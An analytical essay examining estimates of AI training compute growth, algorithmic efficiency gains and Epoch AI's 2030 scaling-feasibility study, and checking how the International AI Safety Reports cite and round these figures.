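According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run as of July 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, about 2.3 years after GPT-4, and trained it with about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. That increase matches growth of 4x a year, whereas 5x a year would have produced an increase of about 42 times.

The match with 4x is partly luck. An error of up to a factor of five in the GPT-4 estimate, in either direction, would put the result anywhere from 2x to 8x a year. The Grok 4 figure is uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what is known about Grok 3 and an assumed increase. Reaching 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time would require 57% utilisation of the chip's peak 16-bit speed, which is above the usual range. A utilisation of 30% to 50% would give 2.6 × 10²⁶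 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and growth since GPT-4 of 3.0x to 3.8x a year. The 5 × 10²⁶ figure could still be right if xAI did some of the training with lower-precision numbers, which the chip processes faster.

Growth was also uneven. If training compute had grown 4x a year from GPT-4, the largest run would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP around May 2024. The first model above that level in Epoch AI's data was Grok 3, released in February 2025. The largest runs were therefore about nine months behind the trend before Grok 4 returned to it.

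If the trend had continued, the largest run would have reached about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. At that date, Epoch had no estimate above Grok 4's for a model from any year, and public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026 seem to be missing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models are limited beyond early 2025. The lack of estimates is not evidence that growth stopped. According to Lee's *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025), the world's largest data centre could already do more than 20 such runs a month in December 2025. That is over 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month, so two months at full use would have been enough to exceed Grok 4. The growth rates are therefore measured only up to about the middle of 2025, and applying them to later models assumes that the trend continued.

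Part of the past growth came from longer training runs, and this part may soon end. Since 2020, the time that developers spend on a frontier training run has grown by about 1.4x a year, but Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers would reach that length around 2027, though it could happen anywhere from 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, compute growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x unless developers added chips faster.

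### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Earlier GPT models each used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP to continue this pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But it probably used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) calls it very likely.

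Until recently, most language models received about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training, the later stage in which developers refine the model's behaviour. Around September 2024, researchers found better ways to teach models to reason in post-training, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. Tripling post-training compute then improved models at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. Since post-training used about 1% of the total, tripling it added about 2% to a run's compute. Epoch estimates that the new methods let a developer match a model's earlier performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, though it says the figure is rough and varies by benchmark.

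Post-training explains how OpenAI could get a better model for less, but not why it didn't apply the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch argues that post-training requires training material that takes time to design and a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI was also under pressure to release a model soon, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. This account is plausible, but Epoch is inferring OpenAI's motives from outside the company.

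GPT-5 was less of an exception than it seems. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. That is growth of under 1.6x a year, while the compute of the largest models grew about 5x a year. The largest models were often not the most capable, so the reports' growth rate is a poor guide to how fast compute grew for the most capable models in those years.

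Epoch expected the slowdown to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. After that, any further increase in post-training compute would require much more total training compute. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but testing the prediction would require an estimate of that model's training compute.

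### Compute outside the final run

Even a correct estimate for a final training run covers only a small part of the compute behind a model. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference (running its models for users). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of its released models accounted for 9.6% of the research and development spending, or about 7% of the total. Most of the rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that OpenAI never released.

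Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, which had published their spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs made up 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending. The OpenAI figures come from documents the company showed investors in September 2024 and rely on projections for the last quarter of that year.

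A developer that uses a tenth of its research compute for final training runs can quickly enlarge its biggest run without buying more chips by cutting back on experiments. It can do this only up to a point, and it needs experiments to learn what to put in the final run. For a few years, the largest run can therefore grow faster or slower than the company's total compute, and a change in its growth rate may only reflect a change in how the company divides compute between experiments and final runs.

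Comparing FLOP between models has also become harder. Reinforcement learning requires a model to produce many answers, which uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pre-training on the same kind of chip, so the same number of FLOP can take several times as many chip-hours in reinforcement learning. There is also no settled way to count compute when one model generates training data for another. If a large model writes a smaller model's training examples, the smaller model's training compute looks low unless the count includes some of the large model's compute.

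### The laboratories' total compute

Total computing capacity avoids some of these problems because it includes experiments and inference as well as final runs. OpenAI is the only leading laboratory to have disclosed its capacity over time. It reported capacity as electrical power, with 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* interprets these figures as the peak power draw of the computing equipment. It converts them to H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, using assumptions about which chips OpenAI had.

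OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is about a 17-fold increase in two years, or roughly 4x a year. Its power capacity only tripled each year, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

This is close to the historical growth rate of training runs, but a growing share of the capacity is used to serve users. Research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and, by Epoch's estimate, about half of its compute in 2025. If capacity grew 4.5x in 2025 while that share fell from three quarters to a half, the compute available for developing models grew only about 3x.

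Epoch AI gives end-of-2025 estimates for the other laboratories. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies use much of their capacity for other things.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
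| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

In May 2026, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of power by the end of the year, which would mean roughly another fourfold increase in computing capacity. OpenAI's own forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power would grow more slowly, by about 2.5x a year. The world's total stock of AI compute grew by about 3x in 2025, so laboratories that grow at 4x have to take a larger share of it every year.

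## How fast training algorithms have become more efficient

Better network designs, training procedures and data let developers reach the same performance with less training compute than before. The International AI Safety Reports treat this as a source of progress separate from larger training runs. If compute growth slowed before 2030, efficiency gains could partly make up for it. How much is hard to say, because efficiency is harder to measure than compute and both full editions base their rate of efficiency improvement for language models on a single study.

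### Effective compute

Researchers express an efficiency gain as the compute it saves. Suppose the best method of 2023 needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain score and the best method of 2024 needs a third of that. The gain is then 3x. A developer could use it to train an equally good model with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or could spend the full 10²⁵ FLOP and get a model as good as the older method would have produced with 3 × 10²⁵. That larger number is the new model's effective compute:

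effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

With compute growing 4x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 12x a year, because the two rates multiply. After three years it is 1,728 times larger, with compute contributing 64x and efficiency 27x.

Efficiency gains, including the 2026 Report's figure of 2–6x per year, refer to compute saved. A 3x gain does not make a model three times as good, since the loss falls only slowly as compute grows. One passage in the Report is unclear about this, describing efficiency improvements as an additional "2–6x performance gain per year".

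The formula also assumes that an innovation saves the same fraction of compute in small and large training runs, which some researchers now dispute.

### A halving time of eight months

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger models and datasets. (Ho and Besiroglu are the two Epoch researchers who also helped write the reports.) They gathered results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The results came from three benchmarks: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and an older collection of English text called the Penn Treebank. Researchers had used all three for many years, which made it possible to compare old models with new ones. The score was perplexity, which rises and falls with the loss.

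About 231 models, dating from 2012 to 2023, had the score, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size that the analysis needed. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50.

Ho and colleagues started from DeepMind's formula for the loss and added time to it. They replaced the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D with "effective" versions that grow each year:

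N* = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D* = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

L = A/(N*)^α + B/(D*)^β

Y is the date of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and n and d are the yearly rates of progress. In the formula, a newer model counts as larger, and as trained on more text, than it really is. If newer models predict text better than their size and data would suggest, the fitted values of n and d are higher. The researchers preferred a version without E, DeepMind's term for irreducible error, because they couldn't estimate it well from their data.

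Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate n + d. For example, if effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score from the rest. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. These halving times correspond to the following yearly gains.

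| Halving time | Gain per year | Gain after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months (fast end of the interval) | 6.3x | 256x |
| 8 months (rounded estimate) | 2.8x | 23x |
| 8.4 months (central estimate) | 2.7x | 19.5x |
| 14.3 months (slow end of the interval) | 1.8x | 5.7x |

Even this interval assumes that the chosen formula is right. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten versions of the formula that predicted best, the central estimate barely changed, to 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, which corresponds to an efficiency gain of between 1.6x and 256x a year.

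They then estimated how much of the improvement came from algorithms and how much from scale, using Shapley values, a game theory method that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Compute scaling accounted for 60% to 95% of the gains and algorithms for 5% to 40%. The share for algorithms was largest early on, at about 41% between a 2012 network and a 2016 one, and was about 11% between that 2016 network and GPT-3. The researchers found no clear sign that algorithmic progress had slowed. They thought it more likely that the share fell because developers had begun to increase compute much faster.

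The largest single innovation they examined was the transformer, the 2017 network design that today's language models are based on. They estimated that it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

The study's best-known figure is a total efficiency gain of about 22,000x between 2014 and 2023. It comes from extending the pooled trend over the whole period and is quite sensitive to the exact rate. Nine years at a halving time of 8.4 months would give only about 7,400x. Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of even 10,000x in their data, and they warned that their work is not compelling evidence that tiny models could match much larger ones by using every modern technique.

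### How the reports used the study

The Interim Report projects that training algorithms will become 3x to 20x more efficient by the end of 2026, or 1.4x to 2.7x a year. The upper end matches the study's central estimate that efficiency doubles every 8.4 months. The lower end is slower than the study's whole interval, probably because it reflects slower progress in other parts of machine learning. The 2025 Report gives a tenfold gain every two to five years for image classification, game-playing and language modelling. At the slowest of those rates, efficiency would improve about 4x in three years.

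The 2025 Report replaced the Interim Report's range with a single figure of 3x a year, or 27x by the end of 2026. Most of the increase comes from rounding. The 2025 Report gives the halving time as eight months, which is 2.8x a year, rounds that up to 3x and compounds it over three years. The unrounded estimate would have given 19.5x. The new projection was therefore above the Interim Report's entire range, even though it relied on a study that was already public when the Interim Report came out. The 2025 Report marked the 3x as more uncertain than its other growth rates.

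The 2026 Report gives 2x to 6x a year, which is the study's interval of 1.8x to 6.3x after rounding. The change from 3x to 2x–6x therefore restores the uncertainty around an old estimate and does not mean that progress sped up. The report's key information goes beyond the study by projecting 2x to 6x for each coming year, since the study's interval is an average rate in data that end in 2023. The interval also covers only pre-training, so it excludes the reasoning methods behind much of the progress since late 2024.

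The 2026 Report states that if algorithmic progress continued "at the upper bound of current estimates", developers could match existing capabilities by 2030 with 10 to 100 times less compute. That range is too low for the upper bound of 6x a year, which compounds to about 1,300x over the four years from the start of 2026 to the start of 2030, and to about 7,800x by the end of 2030. A saving of 10x to 100x over four years corresponds to only 1.8x to 3.2x a year, which fits the lower bound (2x a year gives 16x) and the central estimate (3x gives 81x).

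The mistake matters for any rule that identifies powerful models by their training compute. A capability that requires 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2026 would require 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2030 after a 100-fold efficiency gain, about a quarter of what GPT-4 used. After a 1,300-fold gain, it would require about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than Chinchilla used in 2022. The report's premise implies the second result, but Ho and colleagues warned against this kind of extrapolation. The 10x to 100x range may be the better forecast, although the report does not give a valid argument for it.

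### Why later estimates are higher

Two analyses from December 2025 put the rate well above 3x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model and benchmark on one scale, because most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models score close to the maximum. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty, and its score rises along an S-shaped curve as C increases.

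They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, chosen because models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

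The result depends almost entirely on k, which was estimated from only twelve models. Estimates based on the first two Llama generations were 5x and 4x a year, but the one based on Llama 3.1 was 20x. Extra compute seemed to help less in that generation, so more of the overall improvement was attributed to algorithms. The researchers could not find a reason for the difference. Across the three generations, the intervals run from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x. When the researchers tracked the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9x.

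MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has a still higher figure in its title. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Its analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures catch-up progress, meaning how quickly developers reproduce an existing capability with less compute. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, it tracks the least training compute any model had used to reach that score. The median rate of decline was 16x a year. A mean across the scores, weighted by the author's judgement, was about 60x.

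Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because developers can use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the answers of a model that already has the capability. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, whereas MIRI counted them.

The method also produces some implausible estimates, such as a decline of about 30,000x a year in the compute needed to reach one score level. The first model at that level was Grok 3, which xAI trained with an unusually large amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less. The gap arose because some developers were already more efficient than others, not because algorithms improved tenfold in a week.

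Commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued that a few such compute-heavy models were responsible for the result. The post's author repeated the analysis without Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The mean fell from 57x to 44x, the median stayed at 16x, and Shah withdrew the claim. He agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up progress but still thought the post's estimate was too high, because developers increasingly train for benchmarks and because reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute when they answer. The post's author forecast that matching a particular DeepSeek model a year later would take 20x less compute, and Shah forecast about 13x less.

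Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by a co-author of the 2024 study, surveys the literature and gives its author's best guess, which also includes post-training.

| Source | What it measures | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
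| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models with the best algorithms and data | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| MIRI | Catch-up, overall judgement | 20x | 2x to 200x |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10x | 2x to 50x |

The ranges overlap so much that the estimates do not contradict one another. The estimates are also not fully independent, since MIRI takes its compute figures from Epoch AI, which produced or co-produced the others. Later studies tend to measure more than pre-training, so their figures would be expected to be higher even if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. It seems fairly safe to conclude that 3x is too low for all efficiency gains combined in recent years, but it is much less clear how far the rate at the frontier exceeds 3x.

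Some of the criticism suggests that algorithms have improved more slowly than estimated. The 2024 formula incorrectly assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as one-ninth of its original value.

### Gains that depend on scale

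A more basic objection is that efficiency may not be a single number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000x gain by experiment. They took a small modern transformer and undid well-known improvements, such as newer activation functions and optimisers, one at a time. Most had improved efficiency by less than 2x. The separate gains, including the switch to transformers, multiply to 21.7x, but the measured combined gain was only 7.9x because some of them overlap. After adding estimates from the literature for other innovations, the researchers could account for less than 100x at small scale.

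They looked for the rest in larger training runs. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the kind of network that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes and compared how quickly the loss fell. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extended the trend to 2017 compute levels and got a gain of about 77x, far above the 7.2x that Ho and colleagues had estimated statistically.

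Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360x over an LSTM at 2023 compute levels. Switching to transformers accounts for 352x, and switching from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data to Chinchilla's accounts for another 3.7x. Together, the two changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Both save more compute as training runs get larger.

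This means compute growth can look like algorithmic progress. Epoch AI describes an example from the same research in which the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grew from 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about 2.6x for every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grew 4x a year and this pattern continued, the advantage would grow by about 1.8x a year even if nobody invented anything after the transformer. A comparison with an early transformer instead of an LSTM would show no progress over the same years.

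The experiments were very small, however. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusions concern models at around 10²³ FLOP. According to Epoch's summary, simply extending the line gives a gain of over 20,000x at that scale, rather than the paper's 3,360x, so the total depends heavily on the extrapolation method. The researchers also did not test improvements in data or post-training, which may be a large part of recent progress. The 2024 data cannot settle the matter, because some of the formulas that Ho and colleagues tried allowed the scaling exponents to change, and these predicted the scores almost as well as the one they chose.

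### What efficiency could replace

Whether efficiency gains depend on scale makes a large difference to what would happen if compute growth slowed. If they don't, the two growth rates multiply, so with compute growing 5x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year. The following table shows how long a year of progress at the current rate would take with slower compute growth, for efficiency gains of 3x and 10x a year.

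| Compute growth per year | With 3x efficiency | With 10x efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 5x (no slowdown) | 1.0 years | 1.0 years |
| 2x | 1.5 years | 1.3 years |
| None | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

On these assumptions, efficiency gains would considerably reduce the effect of a slowdown in compute growth but could not fully offset it. They would have to rise from 3x to 15x a year to fully replace compute growth of 5x a year. If some of the gains depend on larger training runs, the delay would be longer. For example, if efficiency gains fell from 3x to 2x a year when compute stopped growing, progress that now takes a year would take almost four.

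Catch-up gains are an even weaker substitute for compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce a capability, but someone first has to train the larger model that provides the answers. At a rate like MIRI's 20x a year, existing capabilities could therefore spread to many more developers without the frontier moving nearly as fast. A developer short of chips would also find it harder to discover new methods, because small experiments can be misleading. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good in small experiments but fail in large ones.

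Gains from better data may depend less on scale. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely explanation than algorithms that work best in large runs. A change in training methods has also outweighed a smaller compute budget at least once, when GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5.

AI systems that do AI research could change these rates. In the model economists and forecasters usually use, progress keeps accelerating if doubling the total research effort so far more than doubles efficiency. Estimates of this return fall on both sides of that threshold. Many assume efficiency gains of 3x a year, and a higher rate would raise them. But they also attribute to research some gains that may have come from larger training runs, and correcting for that would lower them. Epoch's essay concludes that runaway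 progress from software alone is less likely than its author used to think, but still gives roughly a 15% chance that automated research could produce a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a year.

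## The outside analyses behind the feasibility judgement

Better algorithms could only partly make up for slower growth in compute, so AI progress depends heavily on whether developers can keep enlarging their training runs until 2030. The International AI Safety Reports did not include their own calculation of this. They relied mainly on the Epoch 2030 study, which Epoch AI published in August 2024 as *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*.

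### Four limits on one training run

The researchers, led by Jaime Sevilla, asked whether training compute could physically keep growing 4x a year through 2030. They examined four things a developer might run short of: electricity, AI chips, training data and time. They call the time limit the latency wall. It arises because a model learns from its data in batches, one after another, and each batch takes a minimum amount of time, since the calculation must pass through the model's layers in order and the chips must exchange results along the way. A run that has to finish within nine months can therefore get through only a limited number of batches. Developers can use larger batches, but beyond a certain size this helps very little.

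For each limit, the researchers estimated the largest run it would allow if everything else were plentiful. For electricity and chips, they projected the supply in 2030, multiplied it by the share that one developer could devote to one run, and converted the result into FLOP using the expected efficiency of the chips and a run length of two to nine months. The share is based on chip ownership at the start of 2024, when Google had the most chips, about 33% of the total by the researchers' best guess. They assumed a developer would use 80% of its chips for training, which gives 0.33 × 0.8 ≈ 26%. The data estimate starts from the stock of text, images and video and applies the Chinchilla ratio. Under that ratio, compute grows with the square of the data, which is one reason the data estimate has such a wide range.

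Because nobody knows these inputs exactly, the researchers chose a low, a middle and a high value for each (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles) and fitted a probability curve to the three. They then repeatedly drew random values from the curves and calculated the largest run each time, which gave them a range of results. They also made some inputs tend to rise and fall together. For example, growth in data centre power and growth in chip production have a correlation of 0.5 in the model, because companies that invest heavily in chips will probably invest in power as well.

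The results were these 80% intervals, which leave roughly a 10% chance on either side.

| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

The electricity range already combines several estimates. A developer can train a model on one campus or spread the work over data centres in different regions. Spreading it gives access to more power, but the data centres then need fast connections between them, so the smaller of the two limits applies. The developer can choose whichever arrangement allows the larger run:

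C(electricity) = max[C(one campus), min(C(power across regions), C(connections))]

### From four ranges to one number

A training run needs electricity, chips, data and time all at once, so the scarcest of them determines how large it can be:

C(largest run) = min[C(electricity), C(chips), C(data), C(latency)]

The published study has no explicit formula for this last step. Epoch AI shows the four ranges side by side and concludes that runs of up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will likely be feasible by the end of the decade. On a logarithmic scale, this figure is the exact midpoint of the range for electricity, the lowest of the four, so it looks like the central estimate for the tightest limit.

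Combining them that way is slightly generous. If electricity has an even chance of allowing a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the chance that all four limits allow it is at most one half, and lower if the other limits are sometimes tighter. As a rough check, if the four limits are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with the published interval, the chance of a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about one in three, and the median for the largest possible run is about 10²⁹ FLOP. The limits are not independent, because the length of the run and one developer's share of supply affect both electricity and chips. The chance of a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run in Epoch's model should therefore be between one in three and one half.

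"Likely feasible" is thus a stronger claim than the ranges alone support. The researchers would defend it by saying that the ranges are conservative, because they assumed that power supply would not grow beyond what utilities and independent analysts already forecast, and they left out synthetic data (training data that AI models generate). A developer that paid for new power stations three to five years in advance could go further. The conclusion is therefore reasonable, but it is the researchers' own judgement rather than a result of their model. The correction is also small, equal to about six months of growth on trend. It matters more to someone who wants to be confident, because at 90% confidence, electricity alone would limit a run to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a thousand times GPT-4's compute.

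The central estimate also leaves developers no margin, since it almost exactly matches the level training compute would reach by 2030 if growth stayed on trend.

Epoch expected electricity to limit training runs first, followed by chips. It estimated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts, while the best-placed American developer could probably gather about 8 gigawatts across its sites. But electricity may be easier to expand than chip production, so it may not be the limit that holds developers back longest. Many companies can build power stations, and Epoch thought suppliers could add 100 gigawatts given enough notice, whereas a few firms dominate the production of advanced chips and new factories need very specialised labour.

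### What the study leaves out

Epoch AI's analysis explicitly leaves out whether anyone would pay for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is its main omission. Epoch AI estimates that the chips would cost around $200 billion, or about half that if the run lasts twice as long. The researchers think it at least plausible that companies or governments would spend this much.

Supply is hard to separate from willingness to pay, because much of the evidence on supply consists of expansion plans and forecasts from utilities, chip makers and market analysts, which depend on how much demand the companies expect. If investors lost interest in AI, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, would probably build less packaging capacity, which would lower the physical limit in 2030, while greater interest would raise it. The study's ranges therefore describe what would be possible if investment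 went roughly as the industry expected in mid-2024.

The model also has no variable for a sudden shock, such as a conflict that stopped production in Taiwan, or for a law limiting the size of training runs. It covers only US electricity. The researchers note that developers may prefer other countries and that China had installed over a terawatt of generating capacity in the previous decade. Leaving out other countries makes the estimate too low, if anything.

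### How the reports used it

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 reproduced the study's main result in a chart of the four constraints. According to the caption, there are "many orders of magnitude of uncertainty", but training runs 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's appear technically feasible. The report also repeated the study's main qualification, that growth depends on investment.

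The text of the 2025 Report does not mention that Epoch expected electricity to run short first. It says chip production could support a training run using 100,000 times GPT-4's compute, but leaves out Epoch's range. Epoch's median estimate for chips was 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 45,000 times GPT-4's compute, so the Report either rounded up to the next power of ten or used a figure from the upper half of the range.

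The 2025 Report may mistakenly present Epoch's estimate of electricity supply as an estimate of demand. Epoch estimated that campuses supplied with 1 to 5 gigawatts would likely be possible by 2030. The Report states, without citing a source, that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 1 to 5 gigawatts. A run on trend for 2030 would have to last more than 300 days to need only 5 gigawatts, and Epoch assumed a maximum of nine months.

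Their range for the difficulty of connecting chips also differs from the study's latency range. Theirs runs from 10,000 to 10 million times GPT-4's compute, while the study's starts at 150,000 times, or 100,000 if developers can't increase the batch size as models grow. The 10,000 figure presumably comes from the other work the Report cites there, an article by Ege Erdil of Epoch on the obstacles to moving data in runs beyond 10²⁸ FLOP.

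The 2026 Report kept the conclusion but dropped the chart of the four constraints and the paragraph on connecting chips, which contained the only estimate low enough to cast doubt on the forecast. The key information now refers to hard limits in "energy, chips, or data", and neither the main text nor the technical supplement mentions that the earlier analysis included a fourth constraint, latency.

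By contrast, the passage on chips is nearly unchanged from 2025. It still gives three to five years for building a factory and 10% to 40% as one company's share of the world's AI chips. The main change is a warning, added at the end, that nobody knows whether investment will continue at similar levels.

By then the numbers were 18 months old, and the estimate of one company's share used data from the start of 2024. Epoch AI had estimated the world's stock at that time to be 1.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million. Nothing in the passage indicates that anyone checked whether the largest company's share had changed, though it may not have changed much.

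The writers updated the section on electricity more thoroughly. They raised the expected power demand of the largest training runs in 2030 to between 4 and 16 gigawatts and added examples of planned data centres. But they kept a sentence comparing AI's projected electricity use "by 2026" with that of Austria or Finland, even though the report came out in February 2026. Regular assessments normally reuse text, and a passage can still be right two years later, but when two editions use the same words and cite the same study, the second adds no new evidence.

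### Where the other numbers come from

Most of the reports' other figures on scaling also come from Epoch. The other main sources are the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics; the OECD; and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters. The 2025 Report cites the consulting firm McKinsey and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, on how long it takes to build a chip factory.

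| Subject | From Epoch AI or its researchers | From others |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Past growth, both editions | None |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Language models, both editions | Images and games, 2025 |
| Training data | Growth of datasets and stock of data, 2025 | Part of the estimate of when text runs out, 2025 |
| Chips | Share of one company and largest possible run, both editions | McKinsey and CSET on factories, 2025 |
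| Electricity | Chart of the constraints, 2025 | IEA on global use, both editions; Forecasting Research Institute on US use, 2026 |
| Money | AI companies' revenue, 2026 | Companies' own announcements, 2026 |
| Scenarios for 2030 | None | OECD, 2026 |

The outside sources mostly give context for the forecast, such as how much electricity all AI systems use or how long a factory takes to build. Epoch supplies the growth rate, the starting point and the estimate of how far growth can go, so an error in its database of models could affect all three.

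The section on future capabilities in the 2025 Report cites at least 13 works by Epoch or its researchers. Besiroglu or Ho, the two Epoch researchers among the Report's writers, co-wrote six of them (two of the six are versions of the same paper). Besiroglu is also the second author of the Epoch 2030 study. The reference list marks works from for-profit AI companies with an asterisk, so that readers can consider possible conflicts of interest, but does not mark works by the Report's own writers.

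### Epoch's second look in 2025

Epoch AI returned to the subject in September 2025 with a much longer report, *AI in 2030*. It covers compute, investment, data, hardware and energy, and forecasts what AI will be able to do in scientific research. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, but the views are the authors' own, according to a note on the cover. *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025, or about 4x growth a year for five years.

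*AI in 2030* nearly reverses the method of the researchers' 2024 analysis, which estimated supplies and worked out how large a training run they would allow. The newer paper assumes the trend will continue and looks for reasons why it might not. It considers three kinds of reason credible: a change in how society treats AI, such as nervous investors or strict regulation; shortages of chips or energy; and a change in how AI development works, such as AI taking over much of the research. It concludes that none is compelling enough to expect a break before 2030. This approach is common in forecasting, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a slowdown.

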